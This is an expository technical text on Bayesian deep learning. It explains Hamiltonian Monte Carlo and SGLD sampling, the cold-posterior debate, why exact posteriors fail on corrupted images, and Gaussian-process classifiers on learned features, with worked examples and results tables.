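When a variational network predicts badly, the fault may lie in the approximation q or in the posterior it approximates. Telling which requires comparing q with the posterior itself, and sampling makes this possible. A sampler moves through the space of weights and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only the ratio of the posterior probabilities of different weight settings, so the intractable p(D) cancels.

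### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The simplest samplers propose small random changes to the weights, which takes far too long when there are many of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to make long moves. Picture a ball sliding without friction over a landscape whose height at weight setting w is

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

Low ground is where the posterior is high. One iteration has three stages:

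1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Simulate its motion for a fixed time, in many small steps of size Δ.
3. Compare the total energy H = U(w) + |m|²/2 at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). Otherwise, stay at the old weights and count them again.

Each step of the simulation is a leapfrog step, which updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:

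m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)
w ← w + Δm
m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

A real ball would conserve its total energy, so a perfect simulation would always pass the accept-reject test in stage 3. Finite steps introduce errors, which the test corrects exactly.

Suppose the posterior for a single weight is a standard Gaussian, so that U = w²/2 up to a constant and its gradient is w. The ball starts at w = 1 with momentum m = 1 and energy 1. A leapfrog step with Δ = 0.5 changes the momentum to 0.75, then the weight to 1.375, then the momentum again to 0.406. This raises the energy to 1.028, giving an acceptance probability of 0.97. A step with Δ = 1.5 raises the energy to 1.25 and lowers the acceptance probability to 0.78. In a large network the errors from all the weights add up, so the steps have to be very small. Each step also requires computing the gradient over the entire training set.

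### The cheap alternative

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, works with mini-batches. Its update is ordinary gradient descent plus noise:

w ← w − (η/2) ĝ + √η ξ

Here ĝ is a mini-batch estimate of the gradient of U, η is the step size, and ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. The noise keeps the weights from settling at a local minimum of U.

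SGLD usually skips the accept-reject test, and its mini-batches add noise. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that both errors should make the sampled distribution too spread out, and that larger steps make this worse. In the one-weight example, the true variance is 1, but SGLD with η = 0.4 and exact gradients settles at a variance of 1.11. If mini-batches add noise with a variance of 10 to the gradient, it settles at 2.22. Cutting η to 0.04 with the same noise lowers the variance to 1.11, but the sampler then needs about ten times as many steps to explore the distribution as thoroughly.

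### A reference posterior at any price

Izmailov and colleagues ran full-batch HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, to find out what the posterior predicts. They did not propose HMC as a practical method. Their main networks were a 20-layer ResNet for the CIFAR photographs and a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutions with a recurrent network, for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In the ResNet they replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation (FRN), because batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and the likelihood is then hard to interpret. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image.

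Izmailov and colleagues ran each simulated trajectory for a quarter of the ball's period. In a Gaussian valley with standard deviation s, the ball swings back and forth with period 2πs, so after πs/2 its position depends only on the random push and not on where it started. They used the prior's standard deviation for s because most weights in these networks have a posterior about as wide as the prior. For CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5, which gives a trajectory length of 0.70. With Δ = 0.00001, one sample takes about an hour of computing and 70,248 leapfrog steps, each of which requires a full pass through the training data. In a test of larger steps, a tenfold increase in Δ cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%.

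The CIFAR-10 experiment used three chains, which are independent runs from different starting weights. Each chain discarded its first 50 samples and kept 240. Together, the chains took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

Even so, nobody can prove that a chain has found every important region. The standard check is R-hat, which compares the variance of a quantity over all the pooled chains with its average variance within each chain. If the chains are stuck in different places, the pooled variance is larger and R-hat is well above 1, but R-hat can't detect a region that all three chains missed. For the predicted probabilities, R-hat was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For some individual weights it was very large. The chains therefore sampled different weights that made much the same predictions, which is tolerable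 when only the predictions matter.

### What the posterior predicts

On both CIFAR datasets and IMDB, HMC had higher accuracy and lower log loss than ordinary SGD training, a deep ensemble of 50 networks, SGLD and mean-field variational inference. In a smaller IMDB run, with 80 samples from one chain, HMC had an accuracy of 86.6%, a log loss of 0.311 and an ECE of 0.029. So when Bayes by Backprop does worse than an ordinary network, as it did on CIFAR-10 in tests by Shen and colleagues, the posterior itself is probably not the cause.

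HMC compares less favorably on calibration. SGD had the worst ECE on every dataset, but the other methods were close to one another. On CIFAR-10, HMC was underconfident, and the reliability diagrams of the deep ensemble and variational inference lay nearer the diagonal. Single HMC samples were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability that a chain gave the correct class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0, and only the average was moderate. Exact inference gives the right average for the chosen prior and likelihood, but that average may be miscalibrated if the prior or likelihood is wrong.

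Izmailov and colleagues also measured how closely the methods that need less compute reproduce HMC's predictions. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If HMC gives an image class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another method gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the total variation for that image is 0.1. The HMC row below compares one chain with the other two, which shows how close a method could reasonably get. The last column is accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

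| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

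The deep ensemble has no explicit posterior, but its predictions are closer to HMC's than those of variational inference. Izmailov and colleagues write that it is also closer than SGLD in total variation, but their figures show it slightly farther away. The best of the samplers that need less compute than HMC periodically raises its step size to escape one region, then lowers it to explore the next. It has the same accuracy as HMC but predicts a different class for one image in 14, so a good test score is weak evidence that a method has found the posterior.

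### Why it fails on corrupted images

HMC had the lowest accuracy of all on corrupted images (last column), which was surprising because researchers often recommend Bayesian averaging for data that differ from the training set. On the strongest "pixelate" corruption, HMC scored 44% and a single conventionally trained network scored 69%, even though HMC had beaten that network by more than five points on clean images.

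Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to inputs that never vary in training. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights is exactly its prior, and each HMC sample contains a random draw from it. This does no harm on clean digits. But if corruption raises 100 of those pixels to 0.5, and the prior variance is 0.2, the random weights add noise to each first-layer unit with a variance of 100 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 5 (a standard deviation of 2.2). Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pulls these weights to zero, so the corrupted pixels add nothing.

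Averaging over many samples doesn't cancel this noise. The weights average zero, but the noise still shifts the average output because a ReLU, the most common non-linear function in such networks, passes positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero. In a Bayesian model that is linear in its weights, the noise would cancel, and the mean prediction would equal the prediction from the single best setting of the weights.

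Constant pixels are a special case of a linear combination of inputs that is constant in training. Any such combination leaves one direction in the weights at its prior. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior. In a convolutional network, this happens when the small patches under the filter have such a combination. Izmailov and colleagues checked the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions. HMC lost accuracy when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, while the ordinary network lost hardly any. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

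This also explains why methods that need less computation perform better. A deep ensemble averages networks that have each set the unused weights near zero. Mean-field inference probably benefits from treating the weights as independent. When two pixels are equal, it can't represent a well-determined sum of their weights alongside a free difference, so it narrows the distributions of both weights and therefore of their difference.

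The proposed remedy is a prior called EmpCov, for empirical covariance. It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

aΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the weights have prior variance av + ε. Where the inputs never vary, only ε remains, and the random weights are close to zero. The prior uses the inputs but not their labels.

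EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The gains were largest for added noise and for a change of dataset, such as from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles. But even with EmpCov, HMC did worse than a single ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST gained little until the researchers added a second special prior. Heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, did not solve the problem.

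### The dispute over cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues reported in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single SGD network unless one sharpened the posterior artificially. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. For a Gaussian posterior, T multiplies the variance, so T = 0.1 cuts the standard deviation to about a third. This T acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling. If the prior, the likelihood and the inference were all right, T = 1 should be best. A "cold posterior" that predicts better means at least one of them is wrong.

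Izmailov and colleagues blamed data augmentation. They reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wenzel and colleagues' own code and mini-batch sampler, switching augmentation and the type of normalisation on and off:

| Setting | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| FRN, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
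| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| FRN, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helps when the training images are augmented and hurts when they aren't, whichever normalisation the network uses. This is plausibly because shifted and flipped copies carry extra information, but the likelihood still counts each image once. A lower temperature partly compensates by giving the data more weight. In the IMDB experiment, which used HMC itself, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the six temperatures tested, from 0.03 to 10, though colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE.

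Augmentation can't fully explain the effect, which persisted when Nabarro and colleagues (2022) built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way. Aitchison (2021) argued that the labels are misleading, because the makers of image datasets tend to keep only pictures on which several people agree. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.8, three independent labellers would all choose it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The correct log-likelihood is therefore three times the usual one, as if the likelihood had a temperature of 1/3. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) also attribute the effect to the likelihood. A regression model has a noise variance that sets how far to trust each observation. The standard classification likelihood has no such setting, but the temperature can play the same role.

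Those last arguments concern only the likelihood, but Wenzel and colleagues also cooled the prior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that cooling only the likelihood is the same as multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by T. With a Gaussian prior, cooling both is the same as cooling the likelihood and multiplying the prior variance by T. Results from an experiment that cools both therefore can't show whether the likelihood was underweighted or the prior was too wide.

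The most recent comparison suggests that inference is another cause. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained networks on three image datasets without augmentation, using seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Cooling clearly helped the two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON. It made much less difference to particle methods, which train several networks at once and push them apart. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one changed almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding by Odgers and colleagues that mean-field inference can make predictions too variable even while it makes the distribution of individual weights too narrow. In that case, cooling would partly correct the predictions. The study didn't test HMC or SGLD,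 and it tuned each method only lightly, for accuracy, so its results don't conflict with those of Izmailov and colleagues.

The evidence now suggests that cooling helps for several reasons rather than one. It seems unnecessary on clean test data when the sampler is accurate and there is no data augmentation, although the HMC evidence for this comes from very few networks. Cooling often helps with augmentation or a mean-field approximation because it compensates for another error. Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, is harder to fit into this account because it has no curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) nevertheless found that agents using Bayesian networks did better at lower temperatures on a set of simplified Atari games, averaged over 50 runs.

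Cooling doesn't reliably fix the failure on corrupted images either. On MNIST digits with added noise, Izmailov and colleagues closed the gap between HMC and SGD by lowering T to 0.001. In their later covariate-shift paper, they tested T = 0.01 on a wider range of corruptions. This improved results for some kinds of noise but worsened them for brightness changes, and they found no significant gain on average.

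### Sampling at lower cost

Starting the sampler from a good initial point can reduce the computation it needs. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) run variational inference before full-batch HMC, which makes sampling feasible for networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of weights.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) presents MILE, which runs one chain from each trained member of a deep ensemble. HMC's ball speeds up as it goes downhill, but MILE's moves at constant speed, and the gradient changes only its direction. MILE omits the accept-reject test because the total energy error grows with the number of weights, so the test would force the sampler to take smaller steps in larger networks. Instead, MILE monitors the energy error and adjusts the step size to keep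 the resulting bias small compared with the other errors.

Each MILE chain takes 60,000 steps and 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million evaluations for the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC. On a dataset of 17,379 bicycle-hire records, training an ensemble of networks with two hidden layers of 16 units took 5.7 minutes. Sampling then took another 5.4 minutes with MILE or 48.3 with NUTS, and MILE's predictions were slightly better. For the largest network, which had 106,190 weights and classified film reviews, MILE improved slightly on the plain ensemble, with a log loss of 0.491 instead of 0.507.

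MILE needs the full dataset at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to mini-batches. They proved that in the limit of small steps, mini-batch noise doesn't bias the samples if it is equally strong in every direction. In real networks its strength varies by direction, which does bias them. Their method, pSMILE, rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise. It also cancels any step whose energy error is unusually large. In a test of the version without rescaling, removing this check cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 10%, which is chance level.

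They compared pSMILE with older mini-batch samplers on an 18-layer ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a Vision Transformer with 22 million. The transformer learned Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Every method used eight chains or ensemble members for the ResNet and four for the transformer:

| Method | ResNet accuracy | ResNet log loss | Transformer accuracy | Transformer log loss |
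|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | 0.303 | 76.9% | 0.986 |
| SGLD with momentum | 91.0% | 0.291 | 75.8% | 0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | 0.258 | 76.4% | 0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.4% | 0.260 | 77.3% | 0.771 |

All the samplers had a lower log loss than the ensemble, but pSMILE had only a slight advantage over cyclical SGLD on the transformer and none on the ResNet. pSMILE is useful in practice because it tolerates a poorly chosen step size. In a single-chain comparison on the same ResNet, IVON had a poor log loss of 1.62. The settings probably explain much of this, because IVON did far better in Shen and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, which used a different ResNet.

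For the ResNet, each chain ran 15,000 steps on batches of 512 images, using a handful of graphics processors. That is a few hundred passes through the data at most, compared with 60 million for HMC. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, conclude that sampling now takes about as much computation as ordinary training once each chain has a good starting point. They cite other groups' work on a 73-million-weight image network and on 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. They developed MILE and pSMILE, so they have an interest in the claim, but the running times support it for small networks. The claim is only about computation, though, and doesn't show that the short chains sample the posterior as well as the long HMC runs. Short chains that start at trained networks explore the neighbourhood of each one, and a better log loss doesn't show that together they represent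 the posterior.

Prediction still takes a lot of memory and computation. The eight ResNet chains produced 800 sampled networks, which take up about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and every new image has to pass through all of them. Sommer and Rügamer say the two main problems still to solve are compressing such a collection so that it takes fewer resources to run and exploring more of the posterior.

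## How does a Gaussian-process classifier work on top of learned features?

Putting a distribution over a network's weights gives the user only indirect control over how uncertain its predictions are at a given input. With Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty could be almost the same everywhere. A Gaussian process (GP) puts the distribution on the function instead. The user specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs should be correlated, and the uncertainty away from the data follows from that. The mathematics is simplest in regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes.

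### Regression with a kernel

A GP is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The mean is usually zero before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and the most common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²))

Here a² is the prior variance at every input, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ.

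Suppose the training data consist of n inputs X and observed values y, each equal to the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance τ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x, X) the row of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. The observations and the unknown value at x are jointly Gaussian, so the usual rule for conditioning a Gaussian gives an exact posterior mean m and variance v:

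m(x) = k(x, X) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y
v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations, and the posterior variance is the prior variance minus the part that the data explain. With one observation, y = 1 at x = 0, and with a = ℓ = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the mean at x = 0 is 0.91 and the variance is 0.09. At x = 1 they are 0.55 and 0.67, and at x = 3 they are 0.01 and 1.00. Far from the data, every entry of k(x, X) approaches zero, so the subtracted part does too, and the variance returns to a². For a given kernel, the variance v depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the observed values y.

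The user still has to set a, ℓ and τ, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observations averaged over all functions the GP allows. Its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + τ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher for kernels that fit the observations well, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to produce almost any observations.

### From a function to a class

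In *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, Williams and Barber (1998) treated the GP's value f as a logit for two-class problems and converted it into a probability with sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). With more classes, each class has its own GP, and a softmax converts their values into probabilities. The logit function is called latent because the data contain only class labels, not logits.

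Class labels make exact inference impossible. In regression, the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in f, so the posterior is too. In classification, a positive label multiplies the prior by sigmoid(f), which gives a lopsided posterior with no closed form. For a single positive example and a prior variance of 4, numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 1.21 and a variance of 2.53, but numerical integration isn't feasible for thousands of correlated logits.

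Williams and Barber used the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak:

1. Find the most probable logits f̂ at the training inputs, by maximising log p(y | f) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves there. The prior contributes K⁻¹. Each label contributes p(1 − p), where p is the probability at f̂, and these values form a diagonal matrix Λ.
3. Use a Gaussian with mean f̂ and covariance (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹.

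In the one-example case, the peak is at 1.04, where p = 0.739. The curvature is 0.739 × 0.261 + 1/4 = 0.443, and the variance is 1/0.443 = 2.26. Both the mean and the variance are too low because the Gaussian is centred at the peak and misses the longer tail towards large logits. The effect on the probability is small. For a second example at the same input, the exact posterior gives 0.70 and the Laplace approximation gives 0.68.

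At a new input, the mean is k(x, X)K⁻¹f̂. The variance has the same form as in regression, with Λ⁻¹ in place of the noise:

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ k(X, x)

An example near the decision boundary has p(1 − p) close to 0.25, so it counts as a fairly precise observation of the logit. An example that the model already classifies with p = 0.99 has p(1 − p) of about 0.01, so it reduces the variance much less.

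Expectation propagation replaces the likelihood of each example with a Gaussian factor and refines these factors in turn. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found it more accurate than Laplace's method and surprisingly close to long sampling runs. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, recommended it in almost all cases unless computing time is very short. They also found that some methods predict well but estimate the marginal likelihood poorly, which is a problem for anyone who uses that estimate to choose the kernel.

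Variational inference fits a Gaussian to the latent function by maximising an ELBO, as it does for network weights. It became the usual choice for large datasets because, with some additions to the method, its objective is a sum over training examples, so it can be optimised by gradient descent on mini-batches.

### From a Gaussian logit to a probability

All these approximations give the logit at a new input a mean m and a variance v. The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over that Gaussian, and a standard formula comes close to it:

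p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The formula works because the sigmoid closely resembles a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, whose average over a Gaussian has an exact expression. For m = 2, the probability is 0.88 with no variance, 0.87 at v = 0.25 and 0.72 at v = 9. At v = 1 the formula gives 0.845, which matches sampling in the one-weight classifier. Variance pulls the probability towards one half but never past it, so with two classes it can't change the predicted class. Far from the data, the probability approaches one half both because the variance is larger and because an RBF kernel returns the mean to zero.

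The softmax has no such formula, so multi-class models usually draw samples of the logits and average the resulting probabilities. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, avoid sampling by replacing the softmax. They apply a sigmoid to each logit and divide by the sum over classes. The prediction averages each sigmoid with the formula above and then normalises:

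pₖ ≈ qₖ / Σⱼ qⱼ, where qₖ = sigmoid(mₖ / √(1 + πvₖ/8))

With logit means of 2, −2 and −3 and a variance of 1 for each class, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. Raising every variance to 9 changes them to 0.60, 0.23 and 0.16. The method replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which is exact when the sum of the sigmoids doesn't vary. It needs only one variance per class, whereas a full covariance matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries.

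Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and several ways of producing Gaussian logits. With a Laplace approximation over the last layer's weights, the formula had an ECE of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 samples from the same model. Since sampling is more faithful to the model, the formula's lower ECE probably comes from an approximation error that happened to improve calibration. When they replaced the sigmoid with the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, the two ECEs were almost equal (0.0114 for the formula and 0.0118 for sampling).

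Models using the formula also had clearly lower ECE than softmax models with sampling, but part of that gain came from the training loss. Mucsányi and colleagues trained each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which already improved the ordinary networks the models were built on. The formula saves only a little computation for large networks, since drawing 1,000 logit samples adds only about 7% to the time of a ResNet-50 prediction.

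They also derived a distribution over the class probabilities by matching the means and variances to a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. This gives a measure of spread without sampling. Given a random pair of ImageNet photographs, one clean and one mildly corrupted, this measure ranked them correctly 63.9% of the time, against 63.2% for a sampled measure. Neither the formula nor the Dirichlet captures correlations between classes, such as when a model is certain that an animal is a dog but unsure which of two breeds it is.

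### Inducing points

The exact formulas require factorising an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training examples. Computing time grows with n³, so ten times as many examples take about 1,000 times as long. Storage grows with n², and for 5.9 million examples the matrix alone would fill about 280 terabytes at eight bytes per entry.

Inducing points are a small set of m reference inputs Z that stand in for the full training set. Let u be the function's values at Z. Given u, the best estimate of the function at x is

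f(x) ≈ k(x, Z) K_ZZ⁻¹ u

where K_ZZ is the kernel matrix of the inducing points. Training fits a Gaussian q(u) with mean μ and covariance S by maximising

E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

This is the ELBO again, with function values at the inducing points in place of weights. Gradient descent can adjust μ, S, the kernel's settings and the positions of the inducing points together. The main cost falls from n³ to nm². With 60,000 examples and 500 inducing points, that is a factor of 14,400. The prediction at a new input has mean k(x, Z)K_ZZ⁻¹μ and variance

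v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, Z) K_ZZ⁻¹ (K_ZZ − S) K_ZZ⁻¹ k(Z, x)

With an RBF kernel, the variance returns to its prior level far from the inducing points. If these points cover the data badly, the model is too uncertain where it has plenty of training examples.

An inducing-point GP is also a kind of Bayesian neural network layer. Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026), in *SIKA-GP*, show this by factorising K_ZZ = PPᵀ and rewriting the estimate as

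f(x) = b(x) · w, where b(x) = k(x, Z) P⁻ᵀ and w = P⁻¹u

The Gaussian-process layer has random weights w and fixed activation functions b that the kernel determines. Under the prior, the entries of w are independent standard Gaussians. The variational methods for weights therefore apply directly to this layer.

### Learning the kernel

An RBF kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel. A photograph shifted slightly to the left differs from the original in nearly every pixel, so the kernel treats the two as unrelated. More data doesn't solve this. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* that an RBF kernel can use a large dataset only to refine its noise level and length scales. If the length scale is short, each prediction depends on only a few nearby examples, and if it is long, a small random sample of the data would give much the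 same predictions.

Deep kernel learning applies the kernel to features from a network g:

k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′))

The kernel treats two images as close if the network maps them to similar features. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's settings together to maximise the marginal likelihood in regression or the ELBO in classification. Each network weight has a single value rather than a distribution, so the GP's uncertainty doesn't include uncertainty about the learned features. The GP's uncertainty also disappears when the network maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features.

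Inducing points matter even more in some newer applications. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) uses a deep kernel to label every pixel of a scan. Each pixel counts as a training point, so a hundred images of 256 × 256 pixels would supply about 6.6 million. *DTI-GP* (2025) combines a deep kernel with inducing points to predict whether a drug interacts with a protein.

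*Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification* (2026) discusses kernel alignment, an alternative to the marginal likelihood as a training objective. Kernel alignment measures how closely the kernel matrix matches a target matrix built from the labels. For two classes, the target is 1 for a pair of examples from the same class and −1 for a pair from different classes. Maximising the alignment moves examples of the same class closer together in feature space.

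### Stochastic variational deep kernel learning

The first deep kernels handled only regression with a single output and couldn't train on mini-batches. Wilson and colleagues removed both limits with stochastic variational deep kernel learning, or SV-DKL. Training has four stages:

1. Train an ordinary network with a softmax output and the log loss.
2. Remove the softmax and place separate GPs on small subsets of the top-level features. In the experiments, the network had one such feature per class, and each feature had its own GP with an RBF kernel.
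3. Mix the GPs' values with a matrix A to produce one logit per class, and apply a softmax. A starts as the identity matrix and lets the logits of related classes vary together.
4. Train the network, kernels, A and the Gaussian q(u) together by maximising the ELBO on mini-batches.

The softmax makes the ELBO's average over q intractable, so it is estimated at each training step by sampling u = μ + Lε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and L is a matrix satisfying LLᵀ = S, the covariance of q. One sample per step was enough. The samples preserve correlations between inducing values within each GP, which a mean-field approximation would ignore.

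The method is fast because each GP uses only a small subset of the features. Wilson and colleagues place the inducing points on a regular grid and find f by interpolating between neighbouring grid points. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 points for one feature but 100 million for four, so the approach works only if each GP takes very few features as input.

The drawback of giving each GP only one feature is that its variance rises only when that feature leaves its usual range. An unfamiliar combination of individually ordinary values can therefore get a low variance, even though an RBF kernel on all the features would place it far from the data.

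Wilson and colleagues compared SV-DKL with the network alone and with a GP trained on that network's frozen features. The largest task used data on 5.9 million US flights from 2008 to predict whether a flight would be delayed, based on eight facts such as its distance and the day of the week. The ImageNet test used only 20 randomly chosen categories.

| Task | Network alone | GP on frozen features | SV-DKL |
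|---|---|---|---|
| Airline delays | 77.3% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet | 90.1% | not tested | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 20 categories | 68.8% | not tested | 70.7% |

An earlier variational GP on the raw flight data reached about 67.5% accuracy, so most of the improvement over older GPs came from the learned features. The GP layer added about one or two percentage points to the network's accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the extra round of training, since SV-DKL started from the trained network. Training SV-DKL on the flight data took 4.0 hours, compared with half an hour for the network alone.

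These accuracies are far below those of today's image classifiers, and they are weak evidence about calibration. Wilson and colleagues judged SV-DKL mainly on accuracy, reported the log loss only in an appendix, and did not measure the ECE. The log loss fell from 0.474 to 0.461 on the flights, but only from 0.738 to 0.734 for the small network on CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 0.028 on MNIST.

Zhao and colleagues supplied some of the missing calibration figures ten years later, when they compared SV-DKL with their own GP layer. Their layer, SIKA-GP, also gives each feature its own GP. It uses the kernel exp(−θ|x − x′|), for which most of the activation functions b(x) are exactly zero at any given input. With 1,025 inducing points per feature, only 12 are active. On CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer ResNet, they found:

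| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.3% | 1.03 | 0.087 |
| SIKA-GP, trained from scratch | 76.9% | 1.25 | 0.043 |
| SV-DKL, pretrained network | 76.3% | 0.96 | 0.037 |
| SIKA-GP, pretrained network | 76.6% | 0.94 | 0.035 |

SV-DKL converged poorly without pre-training. SIKA-GP trained from scratch and halved the ECE, but its log loss was worse than the ordinary network's, so the lower ECE doesn't mean its probabilities were better overall. With a pretrained network, both GP layers improved on both measures. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the same reduction in ECE with very little extra computation.

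In a separate test on CIFAR-10, SIKA-GP reached 94.6% accuracy with five inducing points per feature and 94.8% with 1,025. The network's features seem to separate the classes so well that the GP only has to learn a simple function.

### Turning labels into regression targets

A GP has an exact posterior for regression but not for classification, so one shortcut is to fit a GP regression to the class labels, treating 0 and 1 as measurements. This is fast and often accurate, but the outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and need recalibrating. *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, 2018) replaces the 0 and 1 labels with better regression targets.

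They treat each label as one observed count for its class. This gives a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities with parameter α = 1 + ε for the observed class and α = ε for the others, where ε is a small constant. One can sample from a Dirichlet by drawing an independent Gamma variable for each class and dividing by their sum. Milios and colleagues replace each Gamma variable with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is Gaussian, so each class now has an ordinary regression problem, with this noise variance and target:

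noise variance = log(1/α + 1)
target = log α − ½ log(1/α + 1)

With ε = 0.01, the observed class has a target of −0.33 and a noise variance of 0.69. Every other class has a target of −6.91 and a noise variance of 4.62. The noise is larger for the other classes because a single observation of a different class is weak evidence about how improbable they are. GP regression then gives a posterior for each class, and a softmax over samples from these posteriors gives the probabilities.

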